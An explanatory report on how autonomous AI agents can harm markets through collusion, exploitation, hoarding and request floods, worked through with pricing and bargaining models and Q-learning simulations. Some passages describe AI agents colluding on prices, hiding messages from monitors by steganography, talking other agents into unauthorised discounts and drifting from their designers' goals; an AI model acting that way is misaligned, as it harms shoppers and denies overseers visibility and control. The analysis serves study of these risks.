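# Market harms from autonomous AI agents: collusion, exploitation, resource monopolisation and denial of service

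## The four harms and the market they occur in

AI agents now set prices, compare products, negotiate with suppliers, book tables and pay for goods on behalf of firms and individuals. When many agents interact in one market, they can damage it in at least four ways. Sellers' agents can together keep prices high (collusion). A stronger agent can profit from another's weakness (exploitation). Agents can take or hold so much of a scarce good that other buyers get none (resource monopolisation), and they can send a shop so many requests that it stops answering (denial of service). Cartels, sharp bargaining, ticket touting and crashed websites all existed before AI agents, but agents act faster and in greater numbers, and they can cause this damage without anyone having asked for it.

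An AI agent is software that pursues a goal set by a person or firm, called its principal. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and adjusts to the results. "Agent" on its own refers to software built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Retailers and traders have used simpler programs for much longer: pricing software that follows fixed rules or learns by trial and error, and bots that repeat one task. Much of the evidence on market harms concerns these older programs and does not automatically apply to language-model agents.

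### Four harms on one retail site

Suppose two large sellers offer similar wireless headphones on the same website. Each has a pricing agent instructed to maximise profit. Many shoppers also send agents, with instructions such as "buy me a good pair for under $70".

Collusion could develop between two pricing agents that track each other's prices and match every cut. After some weeks both agents stop cutting, and the price settles at $50 instead of the $40 that competition would have produced. Shoppers pay $10 more, and some go without headphones. An outsider sees two similar, steady prices, which a rise in wholesale costs would also produce.

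Exploitation is even harder to see. Suppose one seller adds an agent that haggles by chat, and a shopper's agent reveals that the shopper would pay up to $70. The seller's agent quotes $68. The transaction looks like any other sale, and the overpayment shows up only if someone compares what different buyers paid for the same pair. A shopper's agent can also exploit a seller's agent by talking it into a discount the seller never authorised.

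On Black Friday the site offers 300 pairs at $25. Agents hold pairs in their baskets while they look for something better elsewhere. This is a free hold, which keeps an item from others at little or no cost to the holder. Other shoppers find the offer sold out within seconds. Some of the stock later reappears, but the seller may not get it back until the sale has ended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong among groups of AI systems, gives a similar example: an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest.

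Denial of service can happen even when no product is scarce. If 50,000 agents each check the headphone price once a minute, the site receives over 800 requests a second. If it can handle only 500, it will start to fail for everyone, including people who have never used an agent. The outsider sees error pages and a surge of traffic, and cannot tell at first whether the cause is an attack or a popular sale.

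The four harms overlap. An agent that fills shopping baskets also adds load to the store's server. A seller whose agent ties up a rival's stock with free holds faces less competition while the holds last, and can charge more without colluding.

### Competitive price, monopoly price and the collusion index

Judging whether a price is too high requires a benchmark. Suppose two sellers offer headphones that cost them $10 a pair. Each seller's daily sales are 100 pairs, less two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's price. When both charge $40, each sells 60 pairs and earns $1,800 a day. Neither can earn more by changing only its own price for one day, so $40 is the competitive price (in game theory, the one-shot Nash equilibrium price). This is well above cost because the two products differ and some customers prefer one of them.

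The monopoly price is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. In this example it is $55, at which each seller sells 45 pairs and earns $2,025. This price is fragile because a seller that cut its price to $44 while the other stayed at $55 would sell 67 pairs and earn $2,278 that day. The monopoly price therefore lasts only if something stops each seller from undercutting the other. A price held above the competitive level is called supracompetitive.

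The collusion index is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly. If both sellers charge $45, each earns $1,925, and the index is 125 ÷ 225, or about 0.56. The price has moved a third of the way from $40 to $55, but the sellers have captured more than half of the possible extra profit, so the index and the percentage price rise are not interchangeable. The index also doesn't identify the cause of the extra profit, since sellers that merely misjudge demand can score above zero.

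How sellers arrive at high prices matters a great deal to lawyers. In explicit collusion, sellers coordinate by communicated agreement, for instance by promising each other never to go below $50. In tacit collusion, they arrive at high prices only by observing and responding to each other's moves. AI agents make this distinction harder to draw. They may communicate without a monitor detecting it, by hiding messages in ordinary text or in the timing of bids (steganography). Hammond and colleagues also point out that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause, without any message between them. Two copies of one model that read the same market data might well choose the same price.

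Agents can also push prices down. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that shoppers' agents may search more easily than people do and know more about what is on offer, both of which would intensify competition. Whether agents raise or lower prices overall in a given market is an empirical question.

### Harms that no principal asked for

Some of these harms are deliberate. A seller can tell its agent to propose a price floor to rivals, a ticket tout can tell an agent to grab every seat, and an extortionist can tell one to flood a shop with requests. In these cases, an investigator who finds the instruction can identify the person responsible.

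The harder cases are those in which every principal gave an ordinary, lawful instruction. Hadfield and Koh compare the situation to an incomplete contract. Nobody can write down in advance everything an agent should and should not do, so the goal it pursues may differ from the one its designer had in mind. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this the specification-execution gap. Their framework, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, includes a constructed example very close to the headphone market. Several firms tell their sales agents to maximise profit margin on a marketplace whose terms forbid collusion. No firm asks for coordination. Each agent observes that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, and prices settle well above the competitive level.

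A competition authority trying to establish who is to blame for that outcome would find no instruction to collude and no message between the firms. Each agent's pricing decisions look sensible alone, because the harm comes from their combined effect. Separate companies hold the records that might explain the outcome, and their logs cannot be linked unless someone has built a shared system to do it. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. The companies also have little reason to investigate because, as Reid and colleagues observe, most agent failures hurt the organisation that deployed the agent, but successful collusion makes it money.

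Overload and hoarding raise a similar but simpler problem. None of the 50,000 agents in the example above made an unreasonable number of requests.

The rules on liability are unsettled even when a single agent plainly made a single mistake. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported that at an industry panel in June, Courtney Robinson of Akoya, an open-finance company, called liability for purchases the user did not intend "wide open". Companies were negotiating it case by case.

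### Correlated behaviour

Correlated behaviour means that many agents take the same action at once because they share a model, data or instructions. It makes each of the four harms worse but is not a separate harm.

Hadfield and Koh explain that shoppers' agents will sometimes buy the wrong thing. In a large market, these errors cancel out if they are independent and unbiased, and prices still reflect what people want. If the agents all err in the same direction, because they favour one marketplace or because someone has learned to manipulate them, the errors add up and prices stop reflecting what people want.

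On the headphone site, a phrase that tricks one shopper's agent into overpaying will probably work on every copy of that agent. If most agents rank the same pair as the best value, that pair sells out while comparable ones go unsold. If the agents all check for discounts at nine o'clock, requests that the server could have handled over an hour arrive in a few seconds. Sellers whose pricing agents share a model may raise prices in step, even if none of the agents has learned to punish a rival.

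Correlated behaviour can also set off a cycle of switching and price changes. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as insurance or retail energy, with a few sellers and many shopping agents. When one seller trims its price, many agents switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which then does the same. Hammond and colleagues also discuss this "hyper-switching" and worry that in banking it could take the form of a run on deposits.

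### Where the categories come from

The four harms draw on two published classifications. One, a survey by Hammond and colleagues, classifies failures by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and whether their goals coincide. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and the survey uses the term for any outcome that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, and markets are the standard example. The survey also lists seven risk factors that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (groups of agents showing goals or abilities that no member has) and security weaknesses.

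Reid and colleagues sort failures by who governs the agents. An online marketplace belongs to their middle tier, in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. Failures in this tier include deceptive bargaining, mismanagement of shared resources, algorithmic collusion (explicit, tacit or steganographic) and destabilising dynamics, in which many agents act in unison and disrupt the market. These categories correspond roughly to the four harms as follows.

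| Harm | Nearest category in Hammond and colleagues | Nearest category in Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Collusion | Algorithmic collusion |
| Exploitation | Information asymmetries (a risk factor) | Deceptive bargaining |
| Resource monopolisation | Conflict over a common resource | Shared resource management failure |
| Denial of service | Conflict over a common resource | Shared resource management failure, destabilising dynamics |

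Exploitation fits the first scheme least well. A shopper whose agent overpays by $20 loses exactly what the seller gains, so the shopper can recover the money only at the seller's expense. By the survey's definition this is not conflict, even though it harms the shopper. Miscoordination has no row because buyers and rival sellers seldom share a goal.

### Agents in commerce at the end of 2026

Payment companies built much of the infrastructure for agent purchases this year. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. The system lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them, and lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues list comparable systems from Visa and Stripe over the same period. In June, though, Kahn's panellists still complained that a customer could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, partly because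 retailers were blocking outside companies' agents.

By the end of November, agents were completing a small number of purchases. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network between November 26 and 30 as in the 2025 peak season, but that growth started from almost nothing. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites *New York Times* figures that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion. If that total has not shrunk since, recorded agent orders made up at most 0.05% of payments. The true share could be higher, because Stripe may not recognise every agent that types card details into an ordinary checkout page.

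According to Forter, Meta's Muse, which launched in September, placed 53% of agent orders in the week to November 29, followed by xAI's Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. Three products therefore accounted for nine in ten agent orders, a concentration that makes correlated behaviour plausible. That week, 80% of agent orders went through shops' own web pages, up from 15% in early September. An agent using these pages clicks and fills in forms as a person would, so to a shop's defences it looks much like the bots they are designed to block.

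Most of the larger published figures measure something other than purchases by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that AI traffic to US retail sites grew 91% in a year and that these visits led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits, but Adobe was counting people who clicked on a link in an AI service. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, reported a fourfold rise in visits by shopping agents on the retail platform commercetools in one month, but this figure does not cover purchases. Many consumers remain wary of letting an agent spend their money. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cited a finding that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, while only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

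Automation is older and more extensive on the sellers' side. Reid and colleagues report that major retailers run "agentic pricing" systems from vendors such as Revionics, which change prices many times a day in response to competitors. The label does not necessarily mean that a language model sets the price. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within limits that Walmart sets, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Markets with language-model agents on both sides remain rare, which limits what anyone can learn from observing them.

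### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists can use theory to show that an outcome is possible under stated assumptions, and which of those assumptions it depends on, but not how often real markets meet them. In simulations with learning algorithms, researchers can also test whether the outcome emerges without being programmed. The result may still depend on the researchers' choice of demand curve, number of sellers or length of training.

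Controlled experiments with language-model agents provide the best evidence on causes, because an experimenter can change one sentence in the instructions, hold everything else fixed and see whether prices move. But the customers are usually simulated, and the models go out of date within months. A weakness found in a 2024 model may be absent from its successors or take another form in them.

Data from real markets, by contrast, record real prices paid by real people, but analysts usually don't know which sellers use which software or what their costs are. A rise in margins after an algorithm enters the market could therefore have other causes. The existing market data also come overwhelmingly from older pricing software.

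An incident report can prove that something happened at least once, but it can't show how often, because nobody counts the days without incidents. Reported incidents also tend to be the more spectacular ones. Reid and colleagues note that the public incident databases capture harms only once they are public, and that companies worried about their reputation have reason to keep quiet. Collusion and exploitation are especially likely to go unreported because they cause no obvious failure, such as a crashed website.

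A screen is a statistical test that searches prices, bids or traffic for suspicious patterns. Researchers evaluate screens by planting cases and measuring how often the screen detects them and how often it raises a false alarm. In a live market, agents may adapt to the screen, and no one has a complete record of the real cases to check its results against.

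## What economic theory predicts

Economists developed most of the relevant models for firms run by people, long before software set prices. The models are still useful because they isolate the quantities that each harm depends on, and AI agents change several of these at once. For example, an agent can respond to a rival's price cut within minutes and make an extra booking or request at almost no cost.

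### When a high price can last

Two sellers who both charge the monopoly price are each tempted to undercut the other. Suppose each unit costs $2 to supply, and each seller's daily sales are 14 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's price. If both charge the monopoly price of $8, each earns a profit of $36 a day. If one cuts its price to $6.50 while the other stays at $8, its profit rises to $40.50. The headphone market described earlier works the same way with larger numbers.

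| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | $6 | $6 | $32 (πN) |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $8 | $8 | $36 (πC) |
| Seller undercuts as profitably as possible | $6.50 | $8 | $40.50 (πD) |

Suppose both sellers start at $8 and stay there as long as neither undercuts. If either does, both return to $6 permanently. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. A seller thinking of undercutting has to weigh one day of higher profit against lower profit on every day after it. The weight it gives to later days depends on its patience, written δ (delta), the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. If δ is 0.9, a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the day after is worth 81 cents.

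A seller that stays at $8 earns πC every day, which is worth πC ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns πD today and πN on every later day, which is worth πD + δπN ÷ (1 − δ). Staying at $8 is at least as good when

δ ≥ (πD − πC) ÷ (πD − πN)

The numerator is the one-day gain from undercutting, $4.50. The denominator is the gap between the profit from undercutting and the profit under punishment, $8.50. The high price can therefore last if both sellers have a δ of at least 0.53.

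The punishment must also be believable. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, point out that retaliation has to be in the punisher's own interest once the undercutting has happened. A return to $6 meets this condition because neither seller can earn more by charging a different price while the other charges $6. The punishment can be temporary. In the example, two days at $6 are enough to deter undercutting if δ is at least 0.67.

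These are weak requirements. If δ reflects only the interest a seller could earn on its money, a δ of 0.53 corresponds to an interest rate of 89% per pricing period. Two sellers who can see each other's prices and change them daily would meet the condition easily. The length of time an undercutter can profit before its rival responds matters more. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if prices stay fixed for T days, the daily δ raised to the power T must exceed the threshold. With weekly price changes, the daily δ in the example would have to be at least 0.91.

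But the condition shows only that a high price would last once both sellers were charging it. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory does little to explain how an industry settles on such an outcome, or which one it settles on. Many markets satisfy the patience condition and still have competitive prices, so the condition cannot predict whether a market's prices will be high.

### More sellers, unequal patience and hidden prices

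Collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. Ivaldi and colleagues show this for sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes the whole market and competition drives profit to zero. With n sellers, each receives only 1/n of the collusive profit but could capture all of it for a day by undercutting the others. Collusion is therefore sustainable only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. Large groups also find it harder to settle on a price without talking.

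The threat of new competitors has a similar effect. If an outsider has an even chance of entering each period and selling at cost, the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.50 to 0.67, because they have less future profit to protect. Collusion is also more fragile when demand peaks. A seller that undercuts on Black Friday wins unusually many sales but is punished on ordinary days, when it has less business to lose.

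When sellers differ in patience, the less patient one limits the price they can sustain. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove that both sellers must meet the threshold, and that the threshold rises with the price they try to sustain. (In their model, an undercutter can charge only the competitive price, which would lower the threshold in the example above from 0.53 to 0.50.) An impatient seller may therefore weaken collusion without ending it. If one seller in the example has a δ of 0.4, the pair cannot sustain $8, but they can sustain any price up to about $7.49. Even at $7, the collusion index is 0.75.

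An AI agent's patience depends partly on its instructions. Keppo and colleagues treat the period over which a firm tells its agent to maximise profit as the practical equivalent of the discount factor, δ. A firm that asks for the highest profit this week may have an impatient agent even if the firm plans decades ahead.

Sellers also need to notice undercutting. Let ρ (rho) be the probability that the rival detects it. In Keppo and colleagues' model the condition becomes

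δ ≥ (πD − πC) ÷ [πD − πC + ρ(πC − πN)]

If the rival always notices, the threshold in the example is again 0.53. It rises to 0.69 if the rival notices half the time and to 0.92 if it notices one time in ten. Collusion should therefore be easier to sustain when agents can check public web prices every minute, and harder when they negotiate discounts in private chats.

The formula assumes that a seller never mistakes low demand for cheating by a rival. Ivaldi and colleagues also describe a market in which a seller sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes by chance. A seller with no customers can't tell whether it was unlucky or its rival cheated. If it never responded to lost sales, the rival could cheat without being punished, so the sellers must sometimes start a price war even though nobody has cheated. When demand vanishes more than half the time, they cannot sustain collusion.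 Occasional price wars in such a market therefore do not rule out collusion.

### High prices without threats

All of these results depend on punishment. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that banning pricing software that retaliates would not be enough to prevent collusion.

One of the two sellers in the model uses a no-regret learning algorithm. Regret is the extra profit the seller would have made by charging the best single price throughout, given what its rival charged. The algorithm guarantees that the seller's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does. The other seller draws its price at random from the same fixed distribution every round. It never reacts to its rival, so it cannot threaten or punish it.

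A simplified case shows why prices stay high. Suppose the sellers have no costs, and one shopper per round buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to $1. Competition would push the price almost to zero. But suppose the unresponsive seller picks its price at random between zero and $1, with every price equally likely. If the learning seller charges 50 cents, it wins half the time and earns an average of 25 cents a round. Charging either 40 or 60 cents would earn it only 24 cents. The learning seller therefore settles at 50 cents rather than cutting its price further, and shoppers pay 37.5 cents on average.

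The unresponsive seller can do better with a different distribution of prices. It charges close to $1 in more than a third of rounds and spreads its other prices down to about 37 cents, so that the learning seller earns roughly the same at any price in that range. Charging the highest prices slightly more often then draws the learning seller up to nearly $1. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed this case for up to 200 possible prices and found that the shopper pays about 74% of the monopoly price on average. The two sellers earn nearly equal profits.

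The general theorem covers any no-regret algorithm and any opponent that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. It guarantees both sellers a fixed share of monopoly revenue, no matter how finely prices are divided. That share is small (about 1% for the unresponsive seller), so the 74% figure depends on the numerical work. The model assumes two sellers and a shopper who buys the same amount at any price up to the maximum. Real customers who stop buying when prices rise would limit the effect.

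The result depends on one seller not learning. Prices become competitive if both sellers use "no-swap-regret" algorithms, which meet the stricter standard that the seller could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the same happens if both use common "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than the best price's. But a seller facing a no-swap-regret algorithm earns most by not responding to its rival's prices, and the rival then gains nothing by changing its algorithm, so the high price is stable.

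Whether this counts as collusion is disputed. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) argues that it does not, because collusion requires at least two participants and the learning seller is only making the best of the prices it faces. On this view, only the unresponsive seller behaves non-competitively. Roth, who co-wrote the original paper, told Quanta Magazine (*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*) that a seller can have regret by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. Hartline is right about the label, at least if tacit collusion means that sellers respond to each other's moves. But shoppers pay the same high price either way, and a regulator may be unable to distinguish a manipulative seller from a careless one.

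Unequal speed can also raise prices without any threat. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes a market in which one firm updates its prices more often than the other. The slower firm knows the faster one will respond to any price it sets, so it has less reason to charge a low one. In the $6 example, if the slower seller sets its price first and the faster one then chooses its best reply, the slower seller charges $6.29 and the faster one $6.07. Both prices are above the competitive level, and both sellers earn more than $32.

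Algorithms can reach supracompetitive prices even through statistical mistakes. In *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), Hartline distinguishes these algorithms from those that learn to retaliate. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) concerns one such mistake, in which sellers choose the best price according to a faulty estimate of demand.

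### How a stronger agent gets the better deal

In a single bargain, the main theoretical question is how the two sides divide the gain from trade. If a pair of headphones costs a seller $10 and is worth $70 to a shopper, any price in between leaves both better off, and the $60 difference is the gain they divide.

Impatient bargainers get worse prices here too. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each rejected offer makes a deal less valuable to them. If both have a δ of 0.9 per round and the seller goes first, they agree on about $41.60. If the shopper's δ is only 0.8, perhaps because the shopper needs the headphones today, the price rises to about $52.90. An agent that reveals its principal's deadline could therefore cost the principal about $11.

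Information about what the shopper would pay can be worth even more. Suppose half of all shoppers value the headphones at $45 and half at $70, and a seller with no close rival cannot tell them apart. Its most profitable single price is $45, which earns $35 from every shopper, while a price of $70 would earn $60 from only half of them. Shoppers in the $70 group therefore save $25. If their agents reveal what they would pay, the seller can charge them the full $70. If a rival offered the headphones at $40, the seller could not charge either group much more than that.

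A more skilled agent can also exploit the way its opponent learns. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller facing a buyer whose software uses a mean-based algorithm, which favours bids with the best average record so far. In a simplified example, a daily delivery is worth $50 to the buyer. For 100 days the seller gives it away free in return for a high bid, and the software records a total gain of $5,000 from bidding high. The seller then starts charging $100. The software now loses $50 a day, but it keeps bidding high for about another 100 days because high bids still have the better average record. By the end the buyer has paid $10,000 for goods worth $10,000.

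A fixed price of $50 would have earned the seller just as much in that simple case. The method matters when the item's value changes every day and only the buyer knows it, since a fixed price then either leaves the buyer some of the gain or loses sales. Braverman and colleagues prove that their auction can still take almost all of the buyer's value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers and shows that the seller doesn't need to know exactly which mean-based algorithm the buyers use.

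The buyer can defend itself by using another no-regret algorithm, constructed by Braverman and colleagues, against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price. Even a mean-based buyer keeps some of its gain if the auction never rewards bidding above an item's value. The danger is also limited to repeated purchases, such as advertising slots. A seller has no chance to build up a misleading record with someone who buys headphones once every three years.

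### How delegation helps or hurts the principal

A principal often gains by delegating to a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal, an idea Hadfield and Koh trace to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the Rubinstein example, an impatient shopper would save $11 by using an agent that bargained as if it were patient, provided the seller believed the agent was patient.

But both sides can do this. If the shopper's agent and the seller's agent each insist on at least $40 of the $60 gain, no deal is possible and both principals lose. Human negotiators have tastes and limits that their principals can't easily change, whereas a principal can give an AI agent almost any preferences. Hadfield and Koh warn that this flexibility could start a "race to the bottom" in which principals use ever tougher agents and lose the gains they were competing for.

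*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes a similar trap for firms that use regret-minimising software. In its example, two firms' agents decide how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. If both firms give their agents the true production cost, each earns 1/36. If one firm understates its cost to its own agent, that agent produces more, the rival's agent produces less in response, and the dishonest firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive, and when both understate their costs, each earns only 1/50, 28% less than if both had been honest. Customers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

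Misreporting doesn't always leave users worse off. In another game that Kolumbus and Nisan analyse, both users mislead their own agents and both do better than they would with honest instructions. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether delegation helps or hurts, because the answer depends on the game and on how the other side's agent reacts.

In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) gives a general rule that a single principal does best with honest instructions exactly when they already lead the agent to the best action that any instructions could produce. A safety limit can break this condition. Suppose the most profitable bid in an auction is half of what an item is worth to the bidder, but a cautious agent never bids more than 40% of the value its principal reports. A principal who values the item at $100 and reports that value gets a bid of $40. By claiming a value of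 $125, the same principal gets the more profitable bid of $50, so the limit gives principals a reason to lie without preventing the higher bid.

Small errors in delegation matter more at scale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) observes that firms can use agents to negotiate with suppliers they could never afford to approach one by one, so gains and systematic mistakes both spread across many deals. If a buyer's agent concedes 1% too much, the loss is small in one contract but could add up across thousands.

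### Free holds and the commons

Resource monopolisation is a version of the tragedy of the commons. When many people share a resource, each gets the full benefit of taking a little more but bears only a small part of the harm, so together they take too much. The same thing happens with bookings when reserving is free.

Suppose a restaurant has 20 tables. An agent told to arrange a good evening books four of them: one by the window, one outside, one in a quiet corner and a larger one in case friends join. The diner will use only one. If every agent does the same, five diners book all 20 tables. If they cancel their spare tables too late for anyone else to take them, 15 tables stay empty that night.

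Each agent's choice is reasonable from its principal's point of view. Suppose the second table is worth $3 in added flexibility, the third $2 and the fourth $1. If booking is free, the agent should book all four, and the five diners together gain $30 from their spare tables. If 15 other people miss a dinner they each valued at $30, they lose $450. A charge of $4 for each extra table would end the extra bookings, because no spare table is worth that much to the person holding it. A charge of $1.50 would remove only the fourth table.

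The harm also depends on timing and demand. If agents release their spare tables at noon, the restaurant can probably fill them by evening. On a night with only five customers, the extra bookings make no difference. The restaurant could also accept more bookings than it has tables, as airlines do with seats. It would then need to predict how many bookings diners will cancel, and an update to one popular agent could suddenly change that number.

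People could always make four bookings, but most don't because each one takes time and cancelling is awkward. These small inconveniences kept many booking systems working even though no rule required restraint, and an agent removes them.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites theoretical work by Arnosti and colleagues on platforms that match two sides of a market. According to its summary, too many applications destroy much of the benefit of matching, and limiting or redirecting them restores it. An application uses up the recipient's attention much as a booking uses up a table. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether such congestion could cancel out the gains from agents making search easier.

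### A contest in requests

Denial of service can arise when sending more requests improves an agent's chance of getting something scarce. The following illustration uses economist Gordon Tullock's contest model, which describes how much people spend competing for a prize.

Suppose 10 agents compete for checkout slots worth $100 in total. Each agent wins slots in proportion to its share of all requests, and each request costs it c dollars. An agent that sends x requests out of a total of X therefore expects to earn

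100 × (x ÷ X) − c × x

It keeps adding requests until one more costs as much as it brings in. With n identical agents, this happens when the total number of requests is

X = 100 × (n − 1) ÷ (n × c)

The 10 agents send 90,000 requests between them if each request costs a tenth of a cent (c = 0.001), and 900 if each costs 10 cents. They spend $90 in total either way, so making requests cheaper does not leave them better off, and the server has to handle 100 times as many.

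Each agent spends $9 to win slots worth $10. If all ten halved their requests, each would win the same slots and save $4.50. No agent will do so alone, because it would lose slots to the other nine.

In this model, the total number of requests depends far more on the cost of a request than on the number of agents. At a tenth of a cent per request, two agents send 50,000 requests in total, and adding more agents would never raise the total above 100,000. By contrast, in the earlier example of 50,000 shopping agents that each checked a price once a minute, the load grew in direct proportion to the number of agents because they were not competing through their requests.

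The shop could charge for requests, which would turn the $90 from waste into income for the shop. It could also allocate the slots by lottery with one entry per customer, so that extra requests would gain nothing. A lottery works only if the shop can stop one agent from posing as a thousand customers. The model leaves out the possibility that the server fails and nobody gets a slot. Agents that took this risk into account might send fewer requests, but each would still prefer the others to do so.

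### When every agent switches at once

A seller can also be overwhelmed by paying customers. If shopping agents all rush to the cheapest seller, the cycle of switching and price changes described earlier may never settle.

Suppose two energy companies share 1,000 customers. Company A charges $50 a month and company B charges $51. Each raises its price by two cents for every customer it has above 500 and cuts it by two cents for every customer short of 500. Every customer uses an agent that moves them each month to whichever company is cheaper.

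In the first month everyone joins A. A has 500 customers too many and raises its price by $10 to $60, while B has none and cuts its price to $41. Everyone then moves to B, which raises its price to $51, and A cuts its price back to $50. Both prices are now back where they started, so the cycle repeats indefinitely.

The size of the swings depends on how many customers act together. If only 100 customers use such agents and the rest stay evenly divided, the companies alternate between 550 and 450 customers, and their prices move by $1. A market could therefore look stable while few people use agents and become much less stable as adoption grows.

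Customers do not necessarily lose. If they pay the price that attracted them, they pay $50 one month and $41 the next. If the company can raise its price after they join, they pay $60 and then $51. The sellers have a problem in both cases, because each must be prepared for 1,000 customers one month and none the next. A seller without enough capacity will turn people away.

The cycle requires both sides to be short-sighted, with sellers reacting only to last month's customers and agents only to today's prices. Agents that ignored price differences below $2 would never start this cycle, and agents that switched on different days would give prices time to adjust. Reactions take fractions of a second in financial markets, where fast trading programs contributed to a spiral of selling in the Flash Crash of May 2010.

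### Assumptions that real agents may break

These models assume that every participant has a fixed goal and pursues it consistently. A language-model agent's goal may differ from what its designer intended. Hadfield and Koh add that its preferences may change during a long interaction, either because someone reprograms the agent or because the agent changes them itself to serve its current goal.

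Agents may also have options that the models exclude. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read each other's source code before they act. Such an agent could charge a high price only if its rival's code showed that the rival would do the same. In theory this makes cooperation possible in a single encounter, without any later punishment, so the patience condition would no longer apply. An agent might also gain an advantage by not recording certain information, such as a deadline, so that it cannot reveal it.

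The patience condition does not explain how sellers first arrive at a high price, and language-model agents might find this step easier than earlier software did. Keppo and colleagues note that the models' training data include textbook accounts of competition among a few sellers. An agent may therefore recognise, without learning it by trial and error, that a price war would hurt both itself and its rivals. The theory also assumes that sellers make decisions separately, which may not be true when their agents are copies of one model.

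Other departures from the models would reduce the harm. The commons and contest models assume that an agent will take every advantage that has no downside for it. A language-model agent might instead book only one restaurant table, because people usually do or because its developer trained it to consider others. Its principal would then have slightly less choice that evening, and might prefer a competing agent that books four tables.

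## Simulations with algorithms trained by trial and error

Economists have let learning algorithms compete in artificial markets to find out how sellers who never talk to each other could arrive at high prices. Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. It involves no language model.

### How a Q-learning seller chooses a price

A Q-learning seller starts with no information about demand or its rival. It keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face (a state) and a column for each price it might charge (an action). The state is usually the two sellers' prices in the previous period. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the seller's total profit if it charges that price in that state and then charges the price with the highest Q-value in every later period. Later profit is weighted by the seller's patience, δ.

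The seller normally charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. It then observes its profit and the new state, and revises the entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × highest value in the new state)

The learning rate α (alpha) is the weight the seller gives to its latest experience. In a version of the earlier market, each unit still costs $2, but sellers can charge only $6 or $8. Both charged $8 last period, and one seller's entry for charging $6 is now $700. That seller tries $6 while its rival stays at $8, and earns $40 instead of $36. But the highest value in the new state is only $660, because the rival has usually answered such cuts with its own. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the entry falls to 0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.95 × 660), or about $695, even though the cut raised the seller's profit that period. A seller can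 therefore learn to avoid undercutting without any concept of punishment.

A seller that always chose the highest entry would never find out whether its low entries were wrong. Q-learning therefore includes exploration, which means charging a random price some of the time. The seller usually explores constantly at first, then less and less.

### The 2020 pricing experiment

The best-known simulation is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two Q-learning sellers chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each seller's memory held only the two prices from the previous period, so its Q-table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. In the main experiment, the share of prices chosen at random fell from 100% at the start to 67% after 100,000 periods and to less than 2% after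 a million.

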